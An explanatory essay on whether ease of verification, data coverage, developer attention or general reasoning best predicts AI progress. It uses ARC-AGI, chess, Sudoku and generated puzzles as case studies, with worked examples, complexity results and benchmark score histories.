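# Puzzles and games as a test of what predicts AI progress: ARC-AGI, chess, Sudoku and generated reasoning tasks

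## What do these puzzles and games have in common, and what can they test?

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely means forecasting which tasks AI systems will learn to do next. A popular rule of thumb is that they learn fastest where a machine can check the answers. By that rule, AI systems should learn puzzles and games quickly, since a short program can mark a finished Sudoku or reject an illegal chess move. But for years general language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, did badly at many of them, and developers had little commercial reason to improve the models' performance. Models then quickly became good at several of these puzzles and games, in some cases within months. The timing is evidence about what drives AI progress, and most of that evidence comes from four cases.

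ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a test that nobody can prepare for. The third version replaces the static grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out how to play and what counts as winning.

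Chess is the oldest case. The test is how well a general language model plays when it writes its moves as text, not how well a chess engine plays. Engines, which are programs built only for chess, overtook the best human players around the turn of the century. In Sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. Variants add further constraints, such as requiring the digits in a marked group of cells to add up to a given sum. In procedurally generated tasks, a program writes logic puzzles or small deduction problems in any quantity and can also check the answers.

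All four have a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. It may be a rule check (Sudoku), an answer key (ARC grids) or an engine that judges moves (chess). A chatbot's ability to do these tasks well also has little commercial value, unlike the ability to write working software.

### How language models learned to reason

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025), lists two further stages that the major laboratories used at the start of 2025: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's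 judgements of its answers. The review then describes a stage added during that year, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

During training, the model receives a problem, such as a Sudoku grid, and writes out several attempts. A verifier marks each one right or wrong. The training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely, then repeats the process over many problems. Nobody has to show the model how to solve them. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* explains that "verifiable" means that deterministic checks supply the correctness labels, and that those labels are enough for a model to learn complex problem-solving. The problems usually come from mathematics and programming. According to Karpathy, models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until something works, habits that people recognise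 as reasoning.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Longer chains use more test-time compute, which is computation spent answering a question rather than training the model.

A model also plays a game through a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes, gives it tools and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories instead of dropping them. A score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and scores can rise without any model becoming more capable.

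### Two claims about what AI can learn to do

The best-known statement of the rule of thumb is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. The post starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Its first example is Sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while checking a full grid is trivial. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a diet that takes a moment to invent may take years to test.

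Verification leads to progress through training, because anyone who can verify solutions to a task can build a reinforcement learning environment for it and train a model on it. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei calls this verifier's law and breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with the quality of the solution, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

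The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If a model fails at a puzzle that a program can check, a defender of the law can always reply that the puzzle was not yet possible for models of that generation. Without an independent test of what is possible, no failure could ever count against the law. The four cases meet the condition in one sense, because people solve ARC grids and Sudokus, and engines play superb chess. But in that sense of "possible", the law permits a delay of any length between the day a task is solvable and checkable and the day a language model solves it. Wei also believes that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years", but this rough date leaves open which of two equally checkable puzzles will be solved first.

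The post's evidence for the law is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most of them were easy to verify, and AI systems have solved most of them. But Wei says that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, so this history includes too few hard-to-check benchmarks to show that ease of checking made the difference. Karpathy explains the same history differently. He says that benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction and that teams at the laboratories build training environments that closely resemble them, which would mean that AI systems solve a benchmark partly because it is famous.

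The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, makes a rival claim. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate a domain, "with no new science needed", when the pretraining data contain enough knowledge of the task and the task gives a verifiable feedback signal. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) repeated the claim with a slightly stricter second condition, exact feedback on correctness. Read literally, both versions say that the two conditions together are enough. But both papers also treat knowledge as a limit, since they describe the reasoning of current models as bound to what the models know, in a way that human reasoning is not.

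Both papers also link progress to funding. Collecting domain knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, so the January version says automation depends on society's willingness to pay for talent, computing power and data. The April version predicts that industry investment will decide which areas come next, starting where the return is positive. This theory overlaps with Wei's but differs on checkable puzzles that nobody cares about. Under verifier's law, AI should eventually solve them, but under the foundation's account they may remain unsolved indefinitely unless they resemble something that somebody has paid for.

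Karpathy's view has changed in a similar way. In November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, he called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of the new way of building software. By the following spring, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he had settled on a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and remarked that many checkable environments had probably never been used in training because they had little economic use. The same post includes a summary of the talk that he had a language model write, which gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability is about equal to verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. Nobody has measured any of these terms, but multiplying them implies that a task with perfect verifiability and no attention gets no spike.

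### Four predictors and the patterns they predict

These accounts, together with the older idea that models simply become more intelligent, yield four candidate predictors.

*Ease of verification* is how quickly and reliably a machine or a person can check a proposed answer, and how little effort this takes compared with finding one. *Data coverage* is how much material close to the task the model's training data contained. *Developer attention* is the effort AI developers put into a domain through data, training environments, staff and published scores. Its most direct form is targeted training, which is training on a benchmark's own format or close imitations of it. *General reasoning ability* is skill that carries over to tasks nobody trained the model to do.

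Each predictor implies a different pattern in the record. One pattern involves sister tasks, which have nearly the same rules and the same kind of verifier as a famous task but get little attention. An obscure Sudoku variant, for example, is a sister task of the ordinary newspaper puzzle.

| Predictor | Pattern it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of verification | Equal progress wherever checking is equally easy | Two equally checkable tasks improve years apart |
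| Data coverage | Progress in order of data, with the best-documented tasks first | A task with abundant data lags behind one with little |
| Developer attention | Jumps after targeted training, while ignored sister tasks lag | An ignored sister task rises as fast as the famous one |
| General reasoning ability | Jumps in many domains at once when a stronger model generation arrives | A new generation leaps on one benchmark and stands still on its neighbours |

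In practice, the same result can fit several explanations of AI progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* listed the model's near-perfect scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-3 and a computer security test. General reasoning ability would explain these scores. But verification could explain them too, since all three tests have automatic or near-automatic checks, and so could developer attention, since a developer with enough money can work on all three at once. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but still expected the model to do best in verifiable domains and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Puzzles and games cannot test this expectation because they are all verifiable.

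The predictors also affect one another. A reliable verifier makes it easy to generate training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a developer asks a model for new tasks in the style of a benchmark, has it solve them, keeps the solutions that pass the check, trains on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the process. The foundation thinks this loop can reach millions of tasks, enough to cover a domain so densely that a model hardly needs to adapt to anything new in the real test. In such a case, ease of verification makes the data possible, developer attention starts the loop, and the resulting data coverage raises the score. All three contribute to the high score, though it is still fair to ask which one had been missing until then.

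### Why a constant cannot explain a change

That question leads to the main argument against ease of verification as a sufficient predictor. It has three premises.

1. How easily a machine can check answers in a given domain barely changes over time. A program that marks Sudoku grids was as easy to write in 2015 as in 2025.
2. The performance of general language models in some of these domains changed a great deal over a short period.
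3. If a factor has the same value before and after a change, it cannot explain that change by itself.

Something other than ease of verification must therefore have changed. How easy it is to verify answers in a given domain stays the same over time, so if that alone determined the best score of a general language model in the domain, the score would never change.

The third premise is a point of logic, and the disputes concern the other two. Wei points out, against the first, that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. So ease of verification does change in some domains, but it hardly changed for the ARC grids, which have had answer keys since their release, or for Sudoku, where anyone can check a solution against the rules. Generated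 tasks fit the premise less well, because they have no verifier until somebody writes the program, which is already a form of developer attention. Whether the second premise holds depends on the scoring, since a strict pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden.

Defenders of verifier's law can reasonably reply that ease of verification did not change but began to matter once reinforcement learning worked on language models. Before then, being able to check answers easily was of little use for training, because there was no effective way to use the results to improve a model's weights. Wei's post opens with reinforcement learning that "finally works in a general sense", and presents the importance of verification as a consequence. Willison's (2025) review of the year dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini; nearly every other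 major laboratory followed. The ARC record fits this date. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, years of scaling up pretraining had done little for scores on the first ARC puzzles, scores improved with o1 and its successor o3, and base models without test-time reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026.

The reply adds a second term to the equation, R(t), which stands for how well reinforcement learning works on language models at time t. Suppose that S(d, t) = f(V(d) × R(t)). While R is close to zero, V makes almost no difference. When R rises, the score climbs in every domain where V is high. V can therefore help to explain *which* domains improve, even though it is constant over time and so can't explain *when* they improve.

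This defends much of verifier's law and also allows a more precise test of it. If V and R alone determined progress, domains with equally good verifiers should have started to improve together in late 2024 and at similar speeds. Two facts fit that prediction poorly. Language models improved markedly at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, well before the first reasoning models, and Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to pretraining. And when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, a year and a half after o1, the best models scored below 1% on it, even though a program decides unambiguously whether a player has won a level. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. Neither V nor the existence of reinforcement learning changed much between those two dates.

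The reply also leaves open what R is. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may have produced a general skill that then carried over to grids and games. Or R may be close to zero in any domain until a developer builds an environment for it, in which case it should be written R(d, t). The thing that changed would be general reasoning ability in the first case and developer attention in the second. Both explanations are compatible with everything in Wei's post.

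### What four cases can and cannot settle

The predictors are nearly impossible to separate in the domains that matter most commercially. Programming has good verifiers, enormous amounts of training data and obvious economic value, and every major developer works on it, so any improvement there fits all four predictors. Puzzles and games come closer to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher hold some factors steady while others vary. In all four cases, checking is easy and direct economic value is low. Data coverage ranges from centuries of recorded chess games to generated puzzles that did not exist until someone ran the program. Developers' attention varies between cases and over time.

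Not all four domains were neglected or short of data. Chess has always had plenty of data, and ARC-AGI came to attract wide attention. Its 2024 competition offered over a million dollars in prizes, and Chollet and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing ARC scores for their models. A puzzle with no commercial use can gain publicity value once it becomes a benchmark. Developers therefore had no reason to care about the ARC grids for some years but did later, so we can compare the same puzzles before and after they attracted attention.

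Four cases are very weak statistical evidence. With four predictors and four outcomes, some set of weights will usually fit the record perfectly, whether or not the predictors matter. The cases are also not a random sample. People discuss them because language models failed at them conspicuously or improved at them suddenly, and puzzles that models mastered gradually don't get the same notice. Nor are the cases independent, because the same handful of companies built the models in all of them. Developers rarely publish what went into a model's training, so researchers usually have to infer data coverage and developer attention from hints. Even a fully documented success may have no simple explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that reached 87.22 on the public leaderboard for the second set of ARC grids, and attributes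 the result to many complementary choices of design, inference and training rather than any single component.

Four cases can still refute a universal claim. If one solvable puzzle with a perfect verifier stayed unsolved for years after reinforcement learning began to work, then a perfect verifier and working reinforcement learning are not enough to ensure a quick solution. The most informative comparisons are within a case, such as between a famous puzzle and a similar but obscure one, or between the same model with and without a particular kind of training. The rules and the verifier stay nearly the same in these comparisons, which leaves few enough possible explanations for a difference that each can be checked.

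## How easily can an answer be checked in each domain?

Comparing the four cases makes sense only if their answers are about equally easy to check. But people use "easy to verify" for several different procedures, which have different requirements and give a learner different amounts of information.

A program can check any completed Sudoku using only the rules, even if nobody has solved the puzzle before. An ARC grid puzzle doesn't include its rule, so the program has to compare the submitted grid with the designer's stored answer. In a game of chess or a level of ARC-AGI-3, the outcome shows whether the player won, but not which moves helped. A chess engine can score individual moves, but its scores are estimates from a much stronger player.

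Chess uses all four procedures, so how easily an answer can be checked depends on what is being checked. The legality of a move is checked against the rules, and a puzzle answer against a stored solution. A game is scored by its result, and the quality of a single move is graded with an engine.

Domains also differ in who can check an answer. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test from problems that need "privileged information" to check, such as an answer key. A developer has the key during training, but the model doesn't have it on a new problem. So a model can confirm its own Sudoku solution before submitting it, but not its answer to an ARC grid.

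### A Sudoku small enough to check by hand

A 4×4 Sudoku works like the newspaper puzzle, but with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes. Here is a puzzle with four clues, next to its only solution:

```
 Puzzle         Solution

1 . | . .      1 2 | 3 4
. . | . 2      3 4 | 1 2
----+----      ----+----
. . | 4 .      2 1 | 4 3
. 3 | . .      4 3 | 2 1
```

Confirming the solution takes twelve checks, one for each of the four rows, four columns and four boxes, plus a check that the clues are unchanged. A blind search can put any of four digits in each of the twelve empty cells, giving 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible fillings, only one of which is correct. Limiting the search to rearrangements of the missing digits within each row still leaves 6⁴ = 1,296 fillings. For a newspaper Sudoku with 30 clues, the number of checks rises to 27 and the number of blind fillings to 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸.

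These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because hardly anyone solves a Sudoku blindly. In the puzzle above, the third cell of the top row can't hold a 1 (already in the row), a 2 (in the box) or a 4 (in the column), so it must hold a 3. Similar deductions fill the other cells. A conventional program solves a 9×9 grid in a fraction of a second. A good method therefore reduces the gap between checking an answer and finding one from enormous to small.

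Checking an unfinished grid is less reliable. If the solver writes a 4 in the second cell of the top row, no rule is broken yet, but the row has no place left for its 2 because the top right box already contains one. A rule check finds only contradictions already visible in the grid, so it can approve a grid that can no longer be solved.

Checking an answer against the rules and checking it against an answer key can also give different results. Without the 3 in the bottom row, the puzzle has three solutions. A rule check accepts all of them, but a key that stores only one rejects the other two. Anyone who writes a program to generate puzzles therefore has to check answers by the rules or make sure each puzzle has only one solution.

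### Why a chess move has no short proof

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, so theorists study Sudoku on grids of n² by n² cells with boxes of n by n. Checking a filled grid takes 3n⁴ lookups, because there are 3n² rows, columns and boxes in total, each with n² cells. This growth is polynomial, which counts as fast. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution is one such problem, and the filled grid is the proof.

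Solving a large Sudoku is probably harder than checking a solution. Yato and Seta showed in 2003 that generalised Sudoku is ASP-complete, which, as *Reducing the generalised Sudoku problem to the Hamiltonian cycle problem* (2016) explains, implies that it is NP-complete, or at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it. ASP stands for "another solution problem", and the result also means that deciding whether a solved puzzle has a second solution is NP-complete. On very large grids, checking that a puzzle has only one solution can therefore be much harder than checking an answer to it. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teaching with Sudoku, cautions that these results concern a family of puzzles of increasing size and do not directly apply to the 9×9 puzzle, whose size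 is fixed.

Chess is harder than Sudoku. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports a 1981 theorem by Fraenkel and Lichtenstein about chess on an n×n board, where the number of most pieces grows with the board. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is EXPTIME-complete, so any method needs exponentially growing time in the worst case. The corresponding belief about Sudoku is unproved. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof for chess. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that simulate a logic game already known to be this hard, so that White can force a win exactly when the first player can win the logic game. Manurung adds in *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess* that generalised chess is not in NP unless NP equals EXPTIME, which most researchers doubt. There is therefore probably no short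 proof, in general, that a position is winning.

The exact complexity class of generalised chess depends on how the rules end long games. According to *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026), a draw rule that keeps games to a polynomial length makes it PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A ban on repeated positions makes it harder than the original version. Theorists don't expect short proofs under any of these rules.

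Chess moves are hard to check because a move is good only if it works against every reply. A proof that a move wins must answer each reply, then each reply to that answer, and so on. If the opponent has thirty options each time, a proof that covers ten replies in a row contains 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. A proof that the move is the best one must also show that no alternative leads to a better result. A mate in one can be checked without this work, and tables of perfect play cover endgames, but *Solving chess* notes that nobody has a complete solution of the game. The number of possible moves doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. Fraenkel later pointed out that nim, a game of taking objects from heaps, can have more moves than chess and still has a very easy winning strategy.

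Without a proof, an engine searches many lines of play and gives each position an estimated score. These scores are very useful because engines play far better than people, but they can change when the engine searches longer. The engine also has to look for good moves itself to judge someone else's, so it has no shortcut like the twelve checks of the small Sudoku. Checking a chess move is easy today because programmers worked for decades to build strong engines.

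### A rule can fit every ARC example and still be wrong

An ARC answer is easy to check against the answer key, because a grid has at most 900 cells. Without the key, a solver can still test a candidate rule by checking whether it turns each demonstration input into the matching output. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, built a solver around this test. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short programs per puzzle, and the solver kept those that reproduced every example and took a majority vote among their answers.

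The vote was necessary because different rules can fit the same three examples but produce different test grids. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* that about 9% of the programs that fitted every example still produced the wrong test grid. Roughly half of these wrong programs came from puzzles where most of the programs that fitted the examples were right, so a vote would have removed them.

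In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to the first set of ARC puzzles and searched for short programs that would produce the same mistakes. They found programs for about half of the answers. Among the human errors they could model, only 1.7% matched a rule that fitted every example, while 20.9% matched a rule that fitted some examples and failed on others. In one puzzle, people recoloured the rightmost shape instead of the odd one out, which works for the first two examples, but checking the third carefully would have exposed the mistake. The share of errors that fitted every example was 3.0% for a weak model configuration and 6.7% for the strongest model in the study, so the examples may become less useful for catching errors as models improve.

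Some of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have examples that fit more than one answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle with a legend that matches symbols to colours. The examples don't settle whether to read the test grid with the legend as it stands or inverted. All the models chose the simpler reading and were wrong. In another puzzle, the examples leave open whether a pattern that runs over the edge should be cut off or left out. The benchmark allows two attempts per test grid partly because of such cases. Land's system produced up to 29 candidate answers for each of 167 test grids, then had a language model choose between them. For 17 grids, the system failed to pick a correct answer that was among its candidates, though a program with the answer key would have found it at once.

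Models that judge other models' answers have the same problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when AI judges wrongly accepted an ARC answer, they had mostly adopted the other model's interpretation of the puzzle, because its proposed rule seemed to be the only evidence to check.

### When the reward comes only at the end

A reward is *dense* if a learner gets feedback on many of its steps, and *sparse* if it gets feedback only once, after a long series of steps. The result of a chess game is a sparse reward because the learner gets a single win, draw or loss after dozens of moves. A chess engine can provide a dense reward by scoring every position in the game.

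ARC-AGI-3 has a sparse reward by design. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), which used an early version of the games, found that completing a level was the only feedback. In some games, a player can click on any of 4,096 cells at each turn. The player sees how the screen changes after each action, but not whether the change was progress. A player can restart a level at any time, but the restart counts as an action and so lowers the score, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

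The ARC Prize Foundation also designed the levels so that random play would rarely win. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that levels after the introductory one had to remain unsolved through a million steps of random play, and that the foundation accepted a level only if random play won at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. On the first level of one public game, which is meant to be easy, a random player wins 1 time in 355. A learner that starts without knowing the goal may therefore play for a very long time before it receives any reward to learn from.

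A player that completes a level using twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The score therefore separates efficient solutions from clumsy ones, but all failed attempts get zero, including those that came close.

### Is checking really easier than solving?

Some critics reject the general claim that verification is easier than generation. Writing a program that halts is trivial, for example, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but there is no known fast way to confirm that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes without being told what they are. People find the claim plausible partly because they think of problems like Sudoku, which belong to NP, a class defined to contain only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

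A checker can ask for evidence along with the answer. Anyone given the two primes can check that they are prime and multiply them. But the evidence may be too long to read, as it usually is for a chess move.

The halting example doesn't affect the four cases, because it depends on an unlimited range of programs, some of which run forever. A Sudoku has a fixed number of cells, a grid comparison always finishes, and both chess games and ARC-AGI-3 levels can be made to end. But a weaker form of the objection does apply to chess moves and to ARC rules without an answer key, because they take little effort to propose but may take a great deal to confirm. People made checking easy in both domains by building engines and storing answer grids in advance. How easily an answer can be checked therefore partly reflects how much attention a domain has already received.

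### How equal are the verifiers?

The table applies Wei's five criteria to the checks described above. The ratings are not Wei's own.

| Domain and check | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: rules | Yes | Almost instant | Yes | Exact | No, pass or fail |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2: answer key | Mostly, as a few puzzles are ambiguous | Almost instant | Yes | Exact match to the key | No, pass or fail |
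| ARC-AGI-3: level completion | Yes | Instant, but only after the level | Yes, since the games run fast | Exact for the level, uninformative about single actions | Only for completed levels |
| Chess: game result | Yes | Instant, but only after the game | Yes | Exact for the game, noisy for single moves | Barely, with three outcomes |
| Chess: engine score | In theory, but usually without proof | Up to a few seconds | Yes | Good estimate | Yes |
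| Generated puzzles: rules or key | Yes, if the program is correct | Usually almost instant | Yes | Exact, if a stored answer is the only solution | Usually pass or fail |

All the domains do well on speed and scalability, and they differ most in the last two columns. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, but argues that one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. The average shows which of two models is better, but not which of two failed attempts at the same puzzle was closer to correct, and it gives no useful signal to a model that fails every attempt. A developer could instead give partial credit for each correct cell, but if an ARC puzzle changes only a few cells, a model could earn most of the credit by copying the input.

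Answers are therefore about equally easy to check in Sudoku, its variants, the ARC grids and well-made generated puzzles. If models improved at these tasks years apart, differences in ease of checking are unlikely to be the reason. Chess and ARC-AGI-3 are less comparable. Models may have done worse on ARC-AGI-3 than on the older grids in early 2026 partly because its reward is much sparser, which would fit verifier's law. But scores had risen by September, even though the reward was just as sparse.

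## Why did the ARC grid puzzles resist for years and then fall?

The answer keys for the first set of ARC puzzles have not changed since 2019. For almost five years, language models solved hardly any of these puzzles. Then, between May and December 2024, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 5% to 87.5%. The second set, ARC-AGI-2, is harder, but language models took less time to solve most of it. They solved less than 3% in April 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026.

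### What a puzzle looks like and what it tests

This small invented puzzle follows the ARC format. Each digit stands for a colour: 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
Example 1:  input          output

            0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
            0 3 0 3 0      0 3 4 3 0
            0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
            0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0

Example 2:  input          output

            3 3 3 3 0 0    3 3 3 3 0 0
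            3 0 0 3 0 3    3 4 4 3 0 3
            3 3 3 3 0 3    3 3 3 3 0 3
            0 0 0 0 0 3    0 0 0 0 0 3
            0 3 0 3 0 0    0 3 0 3 0 0
            0 3 3 3 0 0    0 3 3 3 0 0

Test:       input          output

            3 3 3 0 3 3 3  ?
            3 0 3 0 3 0 0
            3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

In both examples, black cells turn yellow when green cells completely enclose them. The first example also fits a simple rule that a black cell turns yellow if its row has green on both sides of it. The second does not, because the black cell inside the open U at the bottom has green on both sides and stays black. In the test grid, only the middle of the left-hand ring turns yellow, since the shape on the right has a gap.

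Real puzzles have two or more examples, usually three, and use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, as above, while people see coloured squares.

Chollet introduced the puzzles alongside a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a program that plays Go well after millions of practice games has shown skill but little intelligence. A test of intelligence therefore has to limit practice, so each ARC puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. The test also has to limit the advantage of prior knowledge, and according to Chollet and colleagues, the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object,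 simple geometry and counting, which children acquire before about age four.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first set scored 97% and 98%, and each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds for one from the second. Puzzles in the second set may require a solver to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means.

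### The scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Contest winner, hand-built program search | about 20% | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | |
| November 2024 | Contest entry with test-time training | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | |
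| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | under 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | | 24.03% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro alone | | 31% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
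| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | | 91.25% |

The contest scores programs on private puzzles that no outside company has seen. The programs run without internet access, and since 2025 they have had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, or about three minutes per puzzle. The foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which is unpublished but passes through the companies' servers, so some of it may leak. A gap of a few points between a contest entry and a commercial model is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

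The scores from June 2026 onwards, apart from Chen's, are in ARC Prize's *Results*. Models still differed widely in late 2026. In the same listing, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on the first set and 1.9% on the second in October, close to the best commercial models of two years earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 88.3% one setting lower.

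### Four methods that raised the scores

In 2020, contest entrants had to code their solving methods by hand. The winning program searched for combinations of ready-made grid operations. This kind of search chains operations together (cut out the largest shape, rotate it, recolour it), runs each chain on a puzzle's examples and keeps the chains that produce the correct outputs. With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of four and 10¹⁶ chains of eight, so the search can find only short chains. It also fails when a puzzle needs an operation missing from the library. Entrants still relied mainly on this approach for another three years.

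Program search still had room to improve. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports that a program search with no neural network solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each. That score would have been competitive with the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest, although the two scores come from different puzzles.

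GPT-3 and GPT-4o wrote out the answer grid digit by digit, without first working out a rule. The foundation says they failed because a base model can only recall and blend patterns from its training data, which is of little use when every puzzle has a new rule. Four later methods either let a model adapt to the puzzle it was working on or prepared it to do so.

**Test-time training** changes the model's weights for each puzzle. The ARChitects, the team behind the 53.5% score in 2024, first fine-tuned a language model to write ARC grids as text. Their system then trained it further on each new puzzle's own examples. A common method is to hide the output of one example and train the model to predict it from the others. The system also makes extra practice puzzles by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. Hiding each of three examples in turn, with eight rotations and reflections and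 every possible swap of the nine colours other than black, gives up to 8.7 million versions, all with the same underlying rule. The model then generates several candidate grids, and the system prefers those to which the model also assigns high probability when the puzzle is rotated or recoloured. The system resets the weights before the next puzzle.

This method also relies on easy verification, since each puzzle comes with a few solved examples against which practice answers can be checked. Those examples had been available since 2019, but entrants in 2020 had no language model worth training on them.

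**Synthetic puzzles** can be used to train a model before the contest. A generator for an existing puzzle can produce endless new grids that follow the same rule. Li and colleagues had a language model write new generators, each with its own rule. NVARC, a two-person team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a model of 4 billion weights. The team trained it on 3.26 million samples, many of them synthetic, and then again on each test puzzle. NVIDIA pointed out that this model beat far larger and more expensive ones on the same benchmark.

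More synthetic data doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, started from the released NVARC model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the rest. A model trained on both the real and synthetic puzzles scored 28.61%. Repeated runs of the same model varied by about two points, so this doesn't show that the synthetic puzzles did harm, but they clearly didn't help. One reason may be that they looked unlike real ones. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 70% of the example pairs in the public evaluation puzzles, but in only 10% of those in the synthetic set. Another possible reason is that the model had already seen millions of samples. For raising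 scores, the number of practice puzzles seems to matter less than how closely they resemble the test.

With **long chains of thought**, a reasoning model writes down a possible rule, tests it on the examples and revises it if it doesn't fit, without changing its weights. Chollet and colleagues quote QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, as writing that "maybe each input row is being duplicated three times in the output", then checking the third row. On one puzzle from the first set, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough system, used 138,000. Both solved it, so long chains aren't always necessary.

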